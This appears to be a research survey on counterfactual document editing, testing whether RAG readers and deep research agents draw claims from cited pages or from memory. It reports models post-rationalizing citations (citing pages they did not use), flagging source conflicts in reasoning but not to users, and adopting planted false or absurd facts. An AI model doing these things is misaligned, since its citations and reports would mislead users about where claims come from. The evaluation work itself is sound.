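# Editing retrieved documents to test whether AI research agents use their sources

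## What it means for a report to depend on its sources

An edit test checks whether an AI system's answer comes from the documents it has read. The experimenter changes a fact in one of those documents, asks the same question again, and checks whether the answer changes with it. Researchers also call this counterfactual document perturbation. The test matters most for deep research agents, which are language model systems that plan searches, read many documents and write a long report with citations. Readers will usually take a citation to mean that the fact came from the cited page, but a citation can be accurate in every checkable respect even if the agent did not get the fact from that page.

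### From a question to a cited report

According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the user states the outcome they need and ChatGPT drafts a research plan, which the user can change. ChatGPT later returns a structured report with citations or links "so you can verify the information".

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes one commercial design in unusual detail. A lead agent (a language model that uses tools in a loop) plans a strategy and creates subagents. Each subagent searches for one aspect of the question, reads the results and returns its findings. The lead agent combines these and decides whether to search further. Once it has enough information, it passes the documents and the report to a separate CitationAgent, which finds where citations belong. The system therefore adds citations after it has written the claims.

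Open-source systems divide the work in much the same way. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a searcher that compresses web pages into summaries and snippets, a researcher that turns those into notes with citations, and an orchestrator that assembles the final report. The paper compares this to a game of telephone, since content and citations can both go wrong at each handover. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, it found mistakes in 3.8% of sampled snippets and 70.8% of sampled sentences from the researcher's notes. Those mistakes include missing or incomplete citations as well as invented content, so 70.8% is not the share of sentences that were false. The orchestrator may be working from notes on summaries of a page, and a fact on the page can be lost at several points before it reaches the orchestrator.

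### Documents and parametric memory

A claim in the report can come from one of the documents or from parametric memory, which is what the model learned in training and can state without reading anything. The name refers to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Any current model can name the capital of Germany from memory, along with many less famous facts, and the finished prose doesn't show whether a sentence came from a document or from memory.

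Search agents draw heavily on this memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested several models without tools on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. The best model, MiniMax M2.5, still answered 44.5% of the questions within four attempts. When the models had their tools back, more than half of their search queries built on information that had first appeared in their own reasoning, without any retrieved page suggesting it. When a search returned a document that supported the answer, the models visibly used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

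The documents still affect the answers. When the researchers kept the search tool but removed every document that supported the right answer, the models' average score fell to 6.2%, compared with 26.1% with no tools at all. The unhelpful documents were leading the models away from answers they could have given from memory. These were short questions with a single answer, so the percentages may not carry over to long reports. But agents writing long reports probably also guess first and search afterwards in some cases. An agent that starts with a correct guess and searches for confirmation will tend to end up with a page that supports it, even though the guess came first.

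### Why a supporting citation leaves the origin open

The usual way to check a citation is to compare the claim with the cited page. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gave this check its standard form, in which a statement s is attributable to a source P if an ordinary hearer would agree that "According to P, s". In the paper's example, a Wikipedia paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth (February 1943) and the release date of his album *Wonderwall Music* (November 1968). The paragraph supports the claim that Harrison was 25 when the album came out, though it never states his age. This property is citation support, a relation between two texts that does not depend on how the claim was produced. Audits that go beyond citations do not show where a statement came from either. In *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues,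 2026), an agent searched the web afresh and labelled each statement in a report right, wrong or unknown.

A claim depends on a source if it is in the output because of what the source said, so that altering the source would alter the claim or the way the system reached it. This is different from the source supporting the claim. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar distinction between corroborative attribution, which finds a source that supports the output, and contributive attribution, which finds a source that influenced it. The paper's contributive attribution concerns training data, but the distinction applies equally well to pages an agent retrieves.

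An example from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) shows why a support check can't detect whether a model used the document it cites. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a simpler relative of deep research, software fetches a few passages and a model answers from them. Someone asks such a system for the capital of Germany. Document 1 contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and the system answers "Berlin" and cites document 1. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from memory and then cited a document that agreed, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The answer, citation and document are the same in both cases, so a check that looks only at those three things must give the same result. It can catch post-rationalization only when a cited document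 doesn't support the answer, for instance when the model also cites a document that only praises Berlin's nightlife.

The presence of a citation is no more informative. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) used edited passages to determine whether answers from six small and mid-sized open models came from memory or from the passages. In the four larger models, between 89% and 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, within a few points of the rate for claims from the passages. Scores from an automatic support checker separated the two groups no better than chance. I would give that second result less weight on its own, because the edited passages the checker read contradicted the claims from memory, and a better checker should have flagged them. In the Berlin example, the page does support the claim, so even a perfect checker would pass it.

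### What makes a citation faithful

Wallat and colleagues define a faithful citation by three requirements:

- the cited document is among those the system retrieved;
- the document supports the statement;
- the document had a causal effect on the statement.

Ordinary citation checks cover the support requirement. The causal requirement is hard to observe, so Wallat and colleagues add two conditions that a faithful citation must meet. One is that adding irrelevant documents should not change the citation if the answer stays the same. They tested this by inserting phrases from an answer into other documents.

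The edit test builds on their other condition, which covers changes to the cited document. If someone alters the relevant information, the model should either produce a different statement or change how it arrives at the statement, for example by using other evidence or its memory. Suppose the model took "Berlin" from document 1, and an experimenter changes the document to name Bonn. The model might reject Bonn, fall back on memory and answer "Berlin" again. The condition allows this because the model reached the same answer by a different route. But someone who sees only the two answers can't distinguish this model from one that ignored the document both times.

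Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, go further and argue that no one can tell from input and output alone whether a citation is faithful. They copied internal activations between runs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find the components that control whether it cites. Citation depended heavily on shallow cues, such as the same name appearing in the question and the document, and they conclude that a process running in parallel with the one that produces the answer can generate the citation. They tested one fairly small model on one-fact questions, so large research agents may not cite in the same way. Their general argument is convincing for a single output, and it still holds if the answer stays the same after a document is edited. It is weaker when the answer changes, because if a made-up value appears in the answer only after an experimenter puts it in a document, the document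 is the obvious explanation.

Their work also suggests that an edit test can show whether a claim depends on a page, but not why the citation marker was placed there. In Anthropic's design, a subagent could take a figure from a page, and the CitationAgent could later match the figure to that page. The claim would then depend on the page even though the marker was added afterward.

### The edit as an intervention

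The simplest version of the test changes one fact in a document, keeps the question, the system and the other documents fixed, and compares the answers from before and after the change. Abbas and colleagues pick a value that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replace it throughout the passages with a false one, and ask the question again. If nothing else has changed, the edit must be the cause of any systematic change in the answer.

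Changing "Berlin" to "Bonn" in a retrieved page makes the page conflict with the model's memory, so the answer can show which one the model followed. Deleting the page would be easier, but if the model then gave the same answer from memory, the experimenter would learn only that it could answer without the page.

Keeping everything else fixed is harder with an agent than with a model that reads five passages. Anthropic reports that its agents behave differently from run to run even with identical prompts, and that one may search three sources while another searches ten. A claim may therefore disappear from the second report for reasons unrelated to the edit. To account for this, experimenters need control runs, which repeat the task without the edit. If a claim disappears in 30 of 100 edited runs and 20 of 100 control runs, the rate attributable to the edit is 10 percentage points, and the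 raw figure of 30% would overstate the effect threefold.

Suppose a page gives 1931 as the year a bridge opened, and the experimenter changes it to 1937. The clearest result is adoption, where the new report gives 1937 as its own claim. If 1937 appears in no other source and in none of the control runs, it came from the edited page. Adoption shows that the page can determine what the report states, even when the model could have answered from memory. For 220 of the claims that Abbas and colleagues tested on Qwen2.5-7B, the model could produce the original value without any documents, and in 191 of those cases it still followed the edited passage.

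The report may instead mention the conflict, giving 1937 and adding that the bridge is generally thought to have opened in 1931. Here too the edited text has reached the writer and affected the report, whichever year the report endorses. Abbas and colleagues saw this in about a quarter of their records for Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model they tested, and almost never in those for the other models. Their original scoring rule discarded these cases as undetermined because both values were present, although these cases are among the more informative test results.

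Silent retention, where the report still gives 1931 and mentions no disagreement, is much harder to interpret. The model may have written the year from memory without using the page, or it may have read 1937 and dismissed it as a mistake. Another page may have supplied 1931, or the edited sentence may never have reached the notes. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that a model can use a passage and still give the same answer after the passage is edited, in which case their method would wrongly attribute the answer to memory.

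Models often don't tell the user about such conflicts. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, gave five frontier models multiple-choice questions they could already answer, together with documents that supported a wrong option. Only about a third of the responses flagged the conflict. Gemini and two open-weight models flagged it substantially more often in their reasoning than in the explanation meant for the user. An experimenter who reads only the final report would miss conflicts flagged only in the reasoning. A log of the agent's searches and reasoning, if available, can reveal some of them.

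The new report may also give no opening year at all. The agent may have found two dates and avoided the subject, or visited different pages and never needed the year. Even in the much simpler setting that Abbas and colleagues used, between 19% and 24% of answers contained neither the original value nor the false one. Control runs can show that an edit made omissions more common, but they can't show why a particular omission happened.

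## Replacing the answer in a retrieved passage

The edit test began with early retrieval-augmented systems, in which a retriever fetched passages and a language model called the reader gave a short answer. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) changed the passages to test whether readers used them or repeated answers from training. In one example, the question was whom the United States fought in the First World War, and the passage mentioned the declaration of war on Germany in April 1917. When they replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan", the reader still answered "Germany".

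This technique, entity substitution, became the most popular way to test how question-answering systems handle conflicting information, according to the survey *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense, 2024).

### How the replacement works

The procedure starts with a question, its answer and a passage containing the answer. A program checks whether the answer is a person, date, number, organization or location, and discards the question if it is none of these. It looks up the answer in Wikidata, a public database of facts, to find other names for the same thing. The program then replaces every occurrence of the answer in the passage. If the answer was "Germany" and one occurrence remained, the model could copy it from the passage, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the model had answered from memory.

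In another of the examples, the question is "Who do you meet at the gates of heaven?" and the answer is Saint Peter. The choice of replacement depends on what the experimenter wants to learn:

| Replacement | Example | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Alias: another name for the same entity | Simon Peter | The effect of changing the wording but not the fact |
| Corpus substitution: an entity of the same type, picked at random from the other answers in the dataset | Mary Quant | Whether the reader follows the passage or its memory |
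| Popularity substitution: an entity of the same type with a chosen level of Wikipedia traffic | John Wayne | Whether readers adopt famous names more readily |

Longpre and colleagues also tried replacements of the wrong type, such as "the United Nations" in place of "Saint Peter", which a reader has good reason to reject.

Automatic replacement damages some passages. Human graders judged the answer grammatical in 84% of passages with a corpus substitution, compared with 98% of the originals. When asked to mark the answer to the question, they chose the new answer in 82% of edited passages and the original answer in 91% of unedited ones, so even a careful human would not score 100% on this test. Shaier and colleagues point out that damaged grammar can itself lower a system's performance, regardless of how the system handles the conflict.

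### The memorization ratio

Longpre and colleagues mainly tested T5, a language model from Google, which they trained on questions from a dataset called Natural Questions with one retrieved passage per question. They kept only the questions that the reader answered correctly from the original passage, then gave it the edited version. The reader could give the original answer, the new one or something else. Their main measure compares the first two outcomes:

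memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + new answers)

*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) quotes one of the earlier results, in which the reader gave the original answer 17% of the time and the new one 47% of the time. The ratio of original answers to the total of both is 17 / (17 + 47), or about 27%.

The measure leaves out the other 36% of answers, which is a serious weakness. Longpre and colleagues examined 40 such answers to corpus substitutions and found that the reader model had made up almost half of them. For example, after an edit replaced "El Pollo Loco" with "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird". Another fifth were versions of the original or new answer that the strict scoring had missed.

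The alias edits leave the fact intact, yet the reader still gave some other answer at least 15% of the time. Many of these were also scoring failures, but an experimenter who tried only false replacements would have attributed every such answer to the conflict.

A low ratio doesn't prove that a reader trusts its passages, either. The reader had to answer correctly when given the original passage, but it could have taken the answer from that passage rather than from memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) found that several small models almost never gave a book's real author when the prompt named a false one. Those models couldn't name the real author without the false statement either, so they had no memorized answer to give.

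### What made readers fall back on memory

The ratio depended heavily on how closely the test resembled the training data. For the reader trained on Natural Questions, it was 29.5% on the training questions and 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training. It fell to 1.5% on new questions with unfamiliar answers, and was 9.3% on NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news articles. Most of the memory that this experiment detected therefore seems to have come from training on question-answer pairs rather than from T5's earlier training on general text.

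Larger readers relied on memory more. On familiar questions, the ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest T5 model, with 60 million parameters, to at least 50% for the largest, with 11 billion. Fouilhé and colleagues later found the same general pattern across 31 models, though with large differences between model families. But the larger models had also memorized more of the facts to begin with, which probably accounts for some of the effect. In the same tests, rewording the question could shift a model's reliance on memory by tens of percentage points, so a ratio from a single prompt is a poor basis for ranking models.

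Poor retrieval during training had a similar effect. When Longpre and colleagues trained readers on lower-ranked passages, which contained the answer less often, the readers later ignored edited passages more. This makes sense because a reader that often gets useless passages in training can only improve its score by memorizing answers. Readers trained on passages that always contained the answer learned to look for it there.

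To reduce this reliance on memory, Longpre and colleagues added edited passages to the training data, with the replacement as the correct answer, which made the training set about a quarter larger. The same question now had different answers depending on the passage, so the model couldn't always answer correctly from memory alone. The ratio on new questions with familiar answers fell from 27.1% to 1.9%. Accuracy on unedited passages rose by about 7 percentage points for questions with unfamiliar answers and 4 points on NewsQA, but fell on the training questions.

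*Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied a more elaborate version of this remedy to distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. The models answered questions about scientific papers. Ordinary distillation made the small model more accurate, but when an edit made one of its correct answers wrong, the model kept that answer 35.8% of the time, up from 20.1% before distillation. Training on pairs of documents that supported different answers lowered the rate to 25.9%, still above the original 20.1%.

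### Editing every passage

Chen and colleagues objected that a reader with only one passage was unrealistic. Their retriever's top passage contained the answer to less than half of the questions, but its top 100 contained the answer to almost 90%. They therefore tested Fusion-in-Decoder, a T5-based reader that can combine many passages, and made corpus substitutions in all the passages at once.

| Question set | Passages in training | Passages in test | Original answer | New answer | Memorization ratio |
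|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1 | 1 | 10.1% | 61.1% | 14.1% |
| Natural Questions | 100 | 1 | 1.1% | 71.3% | 1.5% |
| Natural Questions | 100 | 100 | 2.4% | 64.5% | 3.6% |
| TriviaQA | 1 | 1 | 20.6% | 38.6% | 34.8% |
| TriviaQA | 100 | 1 | 8.6% | 56.2% | 13.3% |
| TriviaQA | 100 | 100 | 4.9% | 52.6% | 8.5% |

Reader models trained on 100 passages mostly copied the new answer, even when tested with only one passage. The difference therefore came largely from training, as the earlier results on retrieval would suggest.

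Chen and colleagues still found some memorization, between about 2% and 15%, when every passage had been changed. The 15% figure comes from a set of only 55 questions, where the reader model kept the original answer to 8. On Natural Questions, the memorization ratio was 4.1% when the original answer had appeared in training and 0.5% when it hadn't, so nearly all of the remaining memorization came from training on question-answer pairs.

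The reader could copy an answer without understanding much of the passage. Chen and colleagues also negated sentences, changing "the 1995 Bills won the AFC East", for example, to "the 1995 Bills did not win the AFC East". When they negated every sentence containing the answer, the reader with 100 passages still gave the original answer 71% of the time. A reader that gives a replacement answer has clearly taken it from the passage, but it may only have picked out a name or date of the right kind.

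### Editing only some of the passages

Web pages contradict each other because some are out of date or wrong. Chen and colleagues imitated this by changing the answer in a quarter, half or three quarters of the passages that contained it. In Natural Questions, about 17 of the 100 passages retrieved for each question contained the answer.

When researchers replaced the answer in a random half of the retrieved passages, the reader model gave the original answer 52% of the time and the new one 25% of the time. On TriviaQA the gap was wider, at 59% to 15%. A model that copied its answer from a random passage would have given the two answers about equally often.

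Chen and colleagues concluded that memory decided between the answers when the passages disagreed. When every passage names Taiwan, a reader can answer "Germany" only by contradicting all of its passages. When half of them still name Germany, the reader can copy either answer, and a slight preference from training is enough to decide which. A reader can therefore look almost free of memorization when every passage is changed and still favour the answer it memorized when the passages disagree.

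Random replacements could be another reason for the imbalance, since some were absurd. One edit made "Heartbreak Hotel" the team that the Detroit Lions played on Thanksgiving. But when Chen and colleagues used answers that were correct under a different reading of the question, the split was still 51% to 27%. Their experiment doesn't rule out the possibility that the surrounding sentences still suited the original answer better.

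The choice of passages to edit also mattered. When they edited a random quarter of the passages, the answer changed in about 8% of cases, compared with about 30% when they edited the quarter that the retriever ranked highest. When they edited everything except the three passages the reader paid most attention to, the reader kept its original answer 69% of the time. An unchanged answer may therefore mean only that the experimenter edited a passage the reader was barely using.

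Later studies found other influences on how models choose between disagreeing documents. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave four newer models groups of web documents on contested yes-or-no questions. The models' answers matched the majority of the documents about 70% of the time. Paraphrases of a single opposing document changed the models' answers more often than several distinct opposing documents did. If an experimenter edits only one page, a model may therefore still follow copies of the original claim on other pages.

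### What later tests kept

The readers in both studies are far weaker than current models, so the studies' percentages should not be applied to research agents. Chen and colleagues warned that memorization might not stay rare in models that store much more knowledge.

Two recent experiments with stronger models also show how much the result depends on the setup. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put one false sentence before a question, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 followed it 99% and 98% of the time. When the models had first given their own answer, the figures fell to 85% and 84%. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changed the answer in one of several passages and counted only questions that a model could answer without documents. On TriviaQA, GPT-5.6 adopted the false answer about 20% of the time when the prompt made the documents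 the primary source of truth, and about 8% of the time when the prompt allowed it to prefer its own knowledge. The unedited passages may partly explain these much lower figures.

Later researchers kept the paired comparison of original and edited inputs. Some now change much more of the text. *MemoReason* (2026), for example, replaces familiar entities consistently throughout a document. Researchers also still use a form of the alias edit, paraphrasing the text in a way that should not change the answer. Xu and colleagues found that rewording a document reduced their untrained model's accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, while changing the answer reduced it by 4.5 points. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), an agent passed 92% of such paraphrase tests.

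The scoring is harder to transfer. Longpre and Chen could compare a short answer with two known ones, but a research report may give a figure in one paragraph, round it in another and use it in a calculation elsewhere. Their reader models also had a fixed set of passages. A research agent that finds a surprising date can search again and find the original date on another site, so a test with one edited page can become an unplanned partial edit. The reader models didn't cite sources, so neither experiment could show whether a claim came from the page cited for it.

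## Edits that a model has good reason to reject

The memorization ratio counts it as reliance on memory whenever an agent still reports the original value after an edit, even if the agent read the page and rightly judged it wrong. But the edited pages are false, and people want research agents to notice that. An agent that rejected every absurd edit would get the same score as one that never opened the pages.

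### How a careful reader weighs an edit

Bayes' rule shows when a careful reader should accept an edited value. It combines how likely each value seemed beforehand with how likely the page was to give the new value in either case:

odds for the new value = [P(new) × P(page gives new, if new is true)] / [P(old) × P(page gives new, if old is true)]

Suppose the page about the bridge that opened in 1931 is edited to give 1937, and a reader starts out 98% sure of 1931 and gives 1937 a 1% chance. Suppose also that the page would give 1937 with probability 0.95 if that year were right, and with probability 0.002, by mistake, if 1931 were right. The odds for 1937 over 1931 are then (0.01 × 0.95) / (0.98 × 0.002), or about 4.8 to 1. Even a reader who was almost certain of 1931 should switch, because such a mistake on the page is less likely than a mistake in the reader's memory.

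Now suppose the page gives 1631 for the same steel bridge. Before reading it, the reader puts the chance of that year at 1 in 100,000, and a page would contain this mistake about 5 times in 10,000. The odds are then roughly 50 to 1 against 1631. The reader should therefore adopt 1937 but reject 1631, despite having read both pages with equal care.

These probabilities are only illustrative, and changing them can reverse the result:

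| Case | P(old) | P(new) | Chance of the mistake | Odds for the new value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible edit | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 4.8 to 1 |
| Plausible edit on a careless website | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.48 to 1 |
| Absurd edit | 0.98 | 0.00001 | 0.0005 | 0.02 to 1 |
| Plausible edit, original barely remembered | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 59 to 1 |

If a second, equally reliable page still gives 1931, it cancels out the edited page, and the reader's odds return to 98 to 1 in favour of 1931.

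Language models may not reason like this, but experimenters can test whether their behavior fits the calculation. If it does, models should adopt an edit less often when it is less plausible, and more often when they are less sure of the original. A model that never read the page would show neither pattern, because the edit could not affect its answers.

### From subtle to blatant errors

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested both predictions in *ClashEval*. They collected web pages on six subjects, had GPT-4o write questions about them, and changed the answer in each page by varying amounts.

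| Subject | Questions | Changes to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Drug dosages | 249 | Ten multiples, from 0.1 to 10 times the original |
| News | 238 | The same ten multiples |
| Olympic records | 191 | The same ten multiples |
| Years | 200 | Ten shifts, up to 100 years either way |
| Names | 200 | Slight, significant or comical: "Bob Green" becomes "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface" |
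| Places | 200 | Slight, significant or comical: Miami becomes Fort Lauderdale, "Marisole" or "Miameme" |

The question counts for the subjects add up to 1,278, although the paper's text gives a total of 1,294. Six models from 2024 answered each question without the page and then with it.

The model adopted the value on the page less often the further it was from the model's own answer. In one example, the question was when Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a US House committee. The correct year was 1976, but GPT-4o answered 1975 from memory. The model switched to 1965 when the page gave that year, but stayed with 1975 when the page gave 1899 or 2053.

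However, numerical distance is only a rough guide to plausibility. In another example, the reference answer for the Olympic record in 10,000-metre speed skating is 49.45 seconds, which would require a speed of about 200 metres per second. GPT-4o adopted the most extreme edit, which multiplied this time by ten to give a little over eight minutes. Although this edit was supposed to be a blatant error, it was far closer to a time that a human could skate than the reference answer was.

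As predicted, models also followed the page less often when they were more confident in their own answers. Wu and colleagues could measure this confidence for three models, using the probability that each model assigned to the words of its own answer. Each 10-point rise in that probability lowered adoption by 4.5 points where the effect was strongest and by only about 1 point where it was weakest.

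The paper's best-known finding is that models abandoned correct answers for wrong ones on the page more than 60% of the time. That is true of only two of the six models:

| Model | Page wrong, model right: kept own answer | Page wrong, model right: adopted the page's value | Page right, model wrong: adopted the page's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 88.1% |
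| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 20.8% | 52.9% | 79.3% |

All these rates for wrong pages depend on the mix of edits. Models would probably have adopted the errors more often if a benchmark had contained only subtle ones, and less often if it had contained only comical ones.

The last column helps show whether a model rejected a page or ignored it. Claude Opus kept its own answer 58.5% of the time when that answer was right and the page was wrong, but only 4.2% of the time when its answer was wrong and the page was right. A model that ignored its pages would have kept right and wrong answers equally often, so Claude Opus was probably reading most of the pages and rejecting some of them. But it was presumably also surer of its correct answers, and may have paid less attention to the page in those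 cases.

The setup also affected how often GPT-4o adopted wrong values. The rate fell from 58.2% to 38.3% when Wu and colleagues added four related documents to the edited one. It also fell when the prompt let the model use its own judgment instead of telling it to follow the document. The single-page figures are therefore a poor guide to how often an agent that reads dozens of pages will adopt an error.

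### Coherent passages and crude swaps

An edit can also look wrong because it conflicts with the surrounding text. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, argued that this explained why earlier models had seemed so resistant to swapped entities. In their example, the edited text says that London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C.", which the mention of the monument supports.

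They therefore replaced the swaps with new passages, in four steps:

1. The model answered a question without documents and wrote a passage supporting its answer.
2. ChatGPT wrote a coherent passage supporting a different answer.
3. A separate language model checked that each passage supported the answer it was meant to.
4. The researchers showed the model its own passage and dropped the question if the model now changed its answer, since it had evidently not been sure.

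The models often kept their original answers when given swapped passages, but rarely when given new, coherent passages that opposed those answers. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, two such passages reduced the memorization ratio to 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4.

Xie and colleagues also read 50 cases in which a model had kept its answer despite a coherent passage that contradicted it. They attributed 34 of these cases to the test material: the passage was ambiguous, it contradicted common sense, or the question strongly suggested the original answer. The model therefore had a reasonable excuse for keeping its answer in most of this sample.

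The two kinds of passage may differ in more than coherence. A swapped passage still contains clues to the original answer, while a newly written one argues only for the new answer. That argument seems to affect which answer a model chooses. When ChatGPT was given one passage for each side, it chose the opposing answer 56.7% of the time, but only 18.8% of the time when the researchers cut the opposing passage down to the bare answer. Cutting the supporting passage in the same way made almost no difference. A changed figure in the middle of a web page is more like a bare answer than a passage written to persuade, so models may adopt edits less often in tests on real pages than they did in these experiments.

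A newly written passage also differs from the original in far more than one fact. If the answer changes, the experimenter can't be sure whether the fact, the wording or the extra argument caused the change. A compromise between the two methods is to change the fact in an existing document along with everything that depends on it.

### Passages on both sides

The picture changed when the models saw passages for both answers. These are the memorization ratios on PopQA:

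| Passages supporting the model's own answer | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| 1 of 3 | 30.0% | 50.3% | 21.6% |
| 1 of 2 | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| 2 of 4 | 63.3% | 75.4% | 62.9% |
| 2 of 3 | 86.2% | 91.0% | 72.9% |
| 2 of 2 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 96.0% |

The models' preference for their own answers, which Xie and colleagues describe as confirmation bias, was strongest for well-known subjects, where GPT-4's ratio reached about 80%. A careful reader should also return to what they believed before when equally reliable passages disagree, most firmly on familiar subjects. GPT-4's 65.4% with one passage on each side is therefore not evidence of bias by itself.

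Some of the other results are harder to defend. Doubling the passages on both sides should leave the balance unchanged, yet ChatGPT's ratio rose from 43.0% to 63.3%. The added passages included text from Wikipedia, which may explain part of the rise. The order of the passages should not matter either, but Llama 2 7B kept its answer 33.3% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when the opposing one did. Order hardly affected GPT-4. An experimenter who edits one of several documents should therefore keep the documents in the same order in every run, or randomize the order across many runs.

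### How good automatic swaps are now

Researchers still use automatic swaps because they take little effort and change little else, but many of these swaps are clumsy. Setiawan (2026) built a more careful version of the method in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*. The software identified the type of each name, gave priority to replacements of similar length, removed leftover mentions of the original and discarded swaps that failed a series of checks. Setiawan then rated 200 of the remaining swaps by hand.

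| Rating | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 59% | Mount Etna's last eruption moves from March 2017 to March 1997 |
| Borderline | 28% | Linda Warren replaces the football coach Don Shula, but the next sentence still begins with "Shula retired" |
| Broken | 13% | Indonesia's opponent is the Samuel Adams Brewery instead of the Dutch Empire |

Organizations were the hardest to replace because the category includes companies, sports teams and political bodies. Of those swaps, 41% were broken, compared with 9% to 10% for people and locations. Only one person rated the swaps, so the line between fluent and borderline is that person's judgment.

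A fluent passage can still be unbelievable. In one swap rated fluent, Jaime Jarrín, a baseball broadcaster, takes office as president of India in July 2017. A model that knows Ram Nath Kovind took office then has good reason to reject the passage. An audit of swaps should therefore rate how believable the new fact is as well as how well the passage reads.

In Setiawan's own experiment, the broken swaps made little difference to how often models answered. Three small models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, could answer each question or decline. Each edited passage appeared among four others that didn't contain the answer. The models answered 33.0% of the misleading questions, averaged over five ways of prompting and checking them, and 34.1% when Setiawan counted only swaps rated fluent or borderline. But they answered only 12.0% of these questions correctly without documents, so they usually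 had no correct answer to compare with the edited one. A model with more knowledge would have more basis for detecting a bad swap.

### Plausibility and confidence in newer models

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested GPT-5.2 with plausible and implausible contradictions of what it believed. If a model believed that debris from an asteroid impact had carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction might be that the gravity of Mars had formed them, and an implausible one was that a dance party had.

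When told to answer from memory and disregard the passage, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% if the passage agreed with it, 71.8% if the passage was wrong and implausible, and 33.7% if it was wrong but plausible. Plausible errors were much harder to ignore, as in ClashEval. When GPT-5.2 was told to rely only on the passage, implausible passages lowered its accuracy by about 31 points, evidently because it resisted them despite the instruction.

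This comparison has only two levels of plausibility, so it can't show how steeply adoption falls between them. The two sets of passages may also differ in style, because the plausible ones came from existing datasets, while a language model made the implausible ones by rewriting passages.

The evidence on confidence is more mixed. Jeripity Venkata used Wikipedia traffic as a proxy for how well models knew a fact. When a false sentence came directly before the question, four of the five models followed it at least 94% of the time, even for the most popular subjects. Popularity mattered more when the models had already given their own answers before seeing the false one. In that case, Llama 4 Maverick adopted the false answer for 84.6% of obscure subjects but only 53.8% of popular ones, and the other models showed the same trend.

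A careful reader should have resisted more on the popular subjects in both conditions. The models may not have done so because the prompt gave them a sentence with no source, followed by a question, which looks more like a premise the user wants the model to accept than a web page to evaluate. When the prompt told the models to use their own knowledge, adoption fell from nearly 100% to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model.

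Models resisted absurd edits much less in a medical experiment. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the treatment in clinical trial reports with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance, then gave the reports to nine models. The models mostly answered as if the treatment were real. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, the average share of "uncertain" answers was less than 13 percentage points higher than for the real treatments.

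However, Mo and colleagues had made the same replacement in the question, so this test is quite different from ClashEval. A model may have learned that a SIM card is not a treatment, but it has not learned a result for a trial of SIM cards that could conflict with the report. The questions were also about what the supplied studies showed, so a model could answer correctly without treating the findings as true, although it should still have warned the reader about a toxic treatment.

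Reasoning may make rejection more common. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) taught models edited facts through training rather than retrieved documents. Many of the edits were implausible, such as making Swedish the official language of Japan. When trained only on final answers, Qwen3-32B correctly answered 89.0% of the questions that depended on these edits if it responded immediately, but only 43.6% if it reasoned first. In one case it recalled the edited fact that Harry Kendall Thaw had married Vishal Bhardwaj, called it "fictional" and went back to what it had learned before the edit.

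Realistic edits, such as a new chief executive, caused no such drop. Llama 3.1 70B, which is not designed for long reasoning, fell only from 84.8% to 78.3% on implausible edits. In the Thaw example, the model plainly had the new information but set it aside. An experimenter who saw only the answer would have recorded this as silent retention. Retrieved pages may not have the same effect, because a model can treat a page as someone else's claim and doesn't have to reconcile it with everything else it knows.

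### Designing edits that tell rejection from neglect

One remedy is to make several versions of each edit, from subtle to absurd. If an agent adopts 1937 for the bridge but keeps 1931 when the page gives 1631, it has probably read the page both times. If it keeps 1931 in every version, it may be ignoring the page, or it may be very sure of the year. But four versions of 20 edits, with five runs of each version, require 400 runs before any control runs, and a single deep research run can take many searches.

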